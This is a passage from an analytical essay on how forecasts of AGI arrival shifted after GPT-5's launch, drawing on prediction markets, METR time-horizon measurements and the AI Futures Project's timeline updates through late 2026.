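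This shows that GPT-5 had not ruled out a superhuman coder in 2027. But it gives the model little support, since a flexible model can produce many paths and the forecasters had selected these because they reached the disputed result.

### Metaculus

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland know one another and read the same evidence, so a larger group's forecasts are a useful check. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, publishes the median of the community's answers. Its two best-known AGI questions use very different definitions of AGI.

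"Weakly general AI" is a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is a much lower bar than doing the work of skilled humans in general. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of 2 May 2027 on 18 July 2025, about three weeks before GPT-5's launch. On 31 August, about three weeks after the launch, the median was 19 April 2027, thirteen days earlier. On both dates, the middle half of the forecasts ran from around the turn of 2026 to the spring of 2030, and the later end moved back by less than a month.

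Forecasts did not clearly move in August. Some forecasters may not have returned to revise their answers, and the total number of forecasters rose by only 11. By about 30 October the Metaculus median had moved to 17 October 2027, but a change that late could have had many causes.

The "general AI" question has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, assemble a model car using a robot, and score highly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. According to a summary of a February 2025 analysis on Longterm Wiki, a system could do all this and still not be able to replace human workers. The robot task also makes the question a poor test of GPT-5, which had no bearing on when a machine could build a model car.

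According to Wiblin, the median on this question was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 by late January 2026. Most of that change came before GPT-5. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created*, a guide for general readers, gives a median of 2033 as of July 2025. At the end of October, the Metaculus median was June 2033, and the middle half of forecasts ran from October 2028 to June 2045. With a range that wide, forecasters could disagree considerably about GPT-5 without moving the median much.

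Wiblin says forecasts swung towards later dates in the second half of 2025, mainly because of what people learned about reasoning models. Many had hoped that RL on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models better at messier work such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. People also learned that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Companies could go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but they lacked the chips to go on to 100 minutes.

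RL also turned out to be inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

These are better reasons for a later forecast than a disappointing launch, and GPT-5 hardly features among them. Wiblin mentions it mostly when describing a separate view, popular in the media and universities, that its failure showed AI progress had more or less stopped. He considers that view completely misguided. He is less sure of his own explanation, because AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when the last thing stopped producing gains. His explanation also fits the dates poorly, at least on Metaculus, where the forecast for general AI had already moved at least a year and a half later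 when the second half of 2025 had barely begun.

### Betting markets and share prices

Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, bet on a close measure of whether GPT-5 would shorten timelines. The answer would be yes if the odds of AI passing a demanding Turing test by the end of 2029 were at all higher about a month after the launch than just before it. In October 2025, well after that month had ended, traders put the chance of a yes at 9%. A later copy of the question showed 11%, still with no official result.

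Traders therefore thought the odds had probably not risen. But a "no" could mean a large fall, a tiny one or no change, so the price doesn't measure how far opinion moved. Only about 45 people had taken part.

Manifold also had its own version of Metaculus' general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its expected date was the same in April and December 2025, to the hundredth of a year. The market had the same 23 traders and the same amount bet in both months, so probably nobody had traded in between. The unchanged date is therefore not good evidence that GPT-5 had no effect. A more active market, described by The Information towards the end of the year, gave even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036.

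The real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi mostly offered bets on other things. According to the same article, the odds on these sites that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year were 11% to 15%. Those odds are for an announcement, which a company can make early, late or for commercial reasons.

The bets on which company had the best model had even less to do with AGI. The August contract paid out on the company with the top score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. GPT-5 ranked first there in every category, according to CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research centre. Yet Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31* records that the bet on OpenAI lost and the one on Google won.

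The likely explanation is the contract's scoring rule. Chatbot Arena can adjust its scores for style, so that a model doesn't score higher just for writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August* specifies that the contract would use the unadjusted scores. People who bet on OpenAI could lose because voters liked the look of Google's answers, so a fall in OpenAI's price was not evidence about the date of AGI.

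Share prices are not much better as evidence of when AGI will arrive. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) noted that shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, reached a one-year high on the day of the launch. Altman had just said that OpenAI would need to spend on computing power at "an eye-watering rate". Such spending is good for Nvidia as long as it continues, whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2040.

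Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that investors were smart to barely react to the launch, and took this as a hint that the disappointment was overdone. This is a fair point against the idea that GPT-5 showed AI to be a commercial failure, but investors can expect AI profits without expecting AGI soon. Technology shares fell around 19 and 20 August, but investors had known about GPT-5 for twelve days by then, so the launch alone is unlikely to have caused the fall.

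## How the progress of 2026 changed the reading

For a few months after the launch, OpenAI's next models seemed to confirm that progress had slowed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, came out on 19 November 2025, 104 days after GPT-5. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's, and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, up from 26. Judging by the two 50% figures alone, the horizon was doubling every 430 days.

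METR still called the model on trend, because its horizon lay between the seven-month and four-month trend lines and was statistically compatible with both. METR also projected the horizon OpenAI might reach by April 2026 if the trend held. It deliberately used an aggressive estimate, the 97.5th percentile of its projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes.

### A new set of tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

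| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon rose more than any other model's under the new figures. The doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 became 137 days, down from 197 on the original figures. Ryan Greenblatt had expected GPT-5's horizon to be 1.83 times o3's. It was 1.49 times o3's on the original figures and 1.77 times on the new ones, so his forecast was more accurate than it had looked in August.

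That removes much of the evidence that progress after o3 had fallen back to the long-run rate. But the new figures don't warrant great confidence either, because METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. When the tasks changed, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

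The next jump was much larger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. This was not a proper test of METR's aggressive 13-hour projection, which was for OpenAI's models on the old tasks, but a competitor's model had come close to that figure two months early.

Even people at METR were surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that in mid-January she had forecast a longest horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, she considered this much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

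The time horizon rose from GPT-5's revised figure to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in six months, which is 1.75 doublings, or one every 104 days. But in March METR (2026) found that excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% and hardly changed most other models' horizons. With that reduction, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about 180 days. METR thought the model's high scores on the public tasks were legitimate, so the 104-day figure is probably closer to the truth, but the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are counted.

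The public mood had changed by then. In late February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that METR's latest results had moved it "from feverish to panicked". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The pace by November 2026

METR then built harder tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

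A doubling time of 110 days is much shorter than the 170 days Greenblatt expected in August 2025, and not far from the 96 days he thought would bring month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He gave a pace that fast about a 25% chance. Going from GPT-5's 80% horizon to a month-long one takes 8.6 doublings, which would be complete in August 2029 at 170 days each, or in March 2028 at 110.

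Extrapolating from November 2026 gives a similar date. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for earlier models, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can do tasks of about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% reliability. Month-long tasks at that reliability are then about five doublings away, which would put them in the spring or early summer of 2028. This assumes that the two horizons keep growing at the same rate.

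Comparing the 27 hours directly with GPT-5's horizon gives a slower pace than METR's 110 days per doubling. Over the 470 days between the launch and METR's report, the horizon would have doubled every 132 days starting from GPT-5's original figure (3.6 doublings), or every 161 days starting from the revised figure (2.9 doublings). The 161 days is close to Greenblatt's 170. However, the same model could have quite different horizons on the old tasks and the new, harder ones. METR's estimate is better because a trend through many models depends less on the error in any one of them.

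Later checks support trusting METR's estimate of the doubling time more than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

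Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely more difficult for AI. This does not explain the growth after GPT-5, because the leading models could already handle tasks longer than 30 minutes.

### The AI Futures Project changes direction

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026. Their milestone was the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

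Much of the change came from METR's new tasks and the results of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had thought time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. They also cited the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

Kokotajlo also made a change that was more of a judgement call. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which is about six months at his new rate and roughly a third of the total change in his median.

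Their medians for AGI, by the group's demanding definition, also moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. These were close to their medians in the summer of 2025. In hindsight, both forecasters had overshot in the autumn, and Lifland's two-year move in November lasted less than six months. But their April medians were still later than those they had held when they published *AI 2027*.

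In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the estimate at 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The August update also introduced a way of forecasting that did not need time horizons. Coding uplift is the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI than without it. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought the Automated Coder would need about 20, so uplift minus one had to grow from 1 to 19:

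log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings

At his estimate of five months per doubling, this takes 21 months, until about May 2028. The date depends a lot on the starting uplift. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If uplift was 1.2, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029.

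### Faster research at Anthropic

In November these forecasts moved again, by much more. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. GPT-5 came out during the slower period that METR used for comparison.

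In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up research that much until about five months later. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, which was the most aggressive.

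All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave AGI, by the same definition as before, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. At least some of them now expected it sooner than they had before GPT-5.

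The model had just failed badly, which is a reason to be careful with its new output. Among the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Even with no further speedup of research from AI, one of these put the milestone by the end of 2027. So the forecast of 2027 does not depend entirely on the model, but it depends heavily on METR's findings about one company.

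Outsiders cannot fully check those findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were quite unsure how to combine it.

Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised. He made only minor changes to his forecast in response to METR's assessment because he had already made major ones. In September 2025 his median for AGI was 2031, and he would have bet against 2027 at long odds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, less than a year away. His new view and the AI Futures Project's draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement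 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution was well above that, although the low end of its range was not. Greenblatt, who had predicted GPT-5's time horizon very well, seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress in 2026.

The acceleration was also hard to see from outside the AI companies. Mowshowitz conceded that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The faster trend was clear only when METR included unreleased Anthropic models. Judging the state of the art from the GPT-5 launch had the same weakness, because OpenAI had a stronger reasoning model in-house in August 2025.

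### The claims of August 2025

The safest claim, that AGI would not arrive in 2026, has held up with less than a month of the year left. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead its index of AI capabilities. One research organisation's work is a small sample, but AI that matched skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work should have passed.

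Sriram Krishnan's claim that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong" was therefore right if "imminent" meant within about a year. If it meant by 2027 or 2028, the question is still open, and most of the forecasters who gave GPT-5 the greatest weight as evidence now consider AGI by then more likely than they did before the launch.

Events in 2026 went against the expectation of slower progress. Time horizons kept doubling at close to the faster of the two rates debated in 2025, and research at Anthropic sped up. Progress also extended well beyond software benchmarks. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

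Gary Marcus's claim that scaling had lost steam is harder to judge because it combined two ideas. Progress in 2026 disproved the idea that AI companies were running out of ways to turn more resources into better models, but larger pretraining runs may still have been bringing diminishing returns, since the progress could have come from RL or better methods. In November OpenAI published data showing that its pretrained models had become better at predicting text, which suggests that pretraining was still improving. However, such gains can come from better data and methods as well as from larger runs. Anthropic showed METR detailed figures on pretraining, RL and the computing power used for each, which might help settle this if they were public.

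Jack Clark had said that companies could build AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields by the end of 2026. The strongest evidence for this prediction comes from mathematics, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is beyond what most prize-winning mathematicians achieve. But the prediction covers most relevant fields, which is a much higher bar, and Epoch AI's results count against the prediction. It could also come true without the public knowing, because a company could have such a system and not have released it.

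Greenblatt's list of what would have to happen first allows a more precise check. By September 2026, AI was supposed to complete most engineering tasks that take many months inside an AI company. In November the best public models succeeded half the time at tasks of up to 27 hours. This beat the 16 hours METR's trend had implied for the end of the year, but was still far short of many months. Clark's date is probably too early, though by less than it seemed in the autumn of 2025.

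### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

It remains unclear how far AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work where success is harder to measure. METR's November results give some reason for doubt. METR had models design new tests of AI and asked its own staff to score them. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check the answer, which is rarely possible when someone is choosing a research direction. But METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score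 tasks too, so low scores today do not show that progress there has stalled.

The gap may be large even within AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the lengths of tasks that models completed in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this difference could arise because METR times people who are new to each project, and they work more slowly than a company's own staff. But that should make the horizons differ by a roughly constant factor, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

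For the shortest timelines, the most important open-ended skill is research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In August, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this skill. If the results hold up, they are one of the better reasons to expect automated research soon. But the test used tasks with verifiable answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would choose among experiments whose value might not become clear for months.
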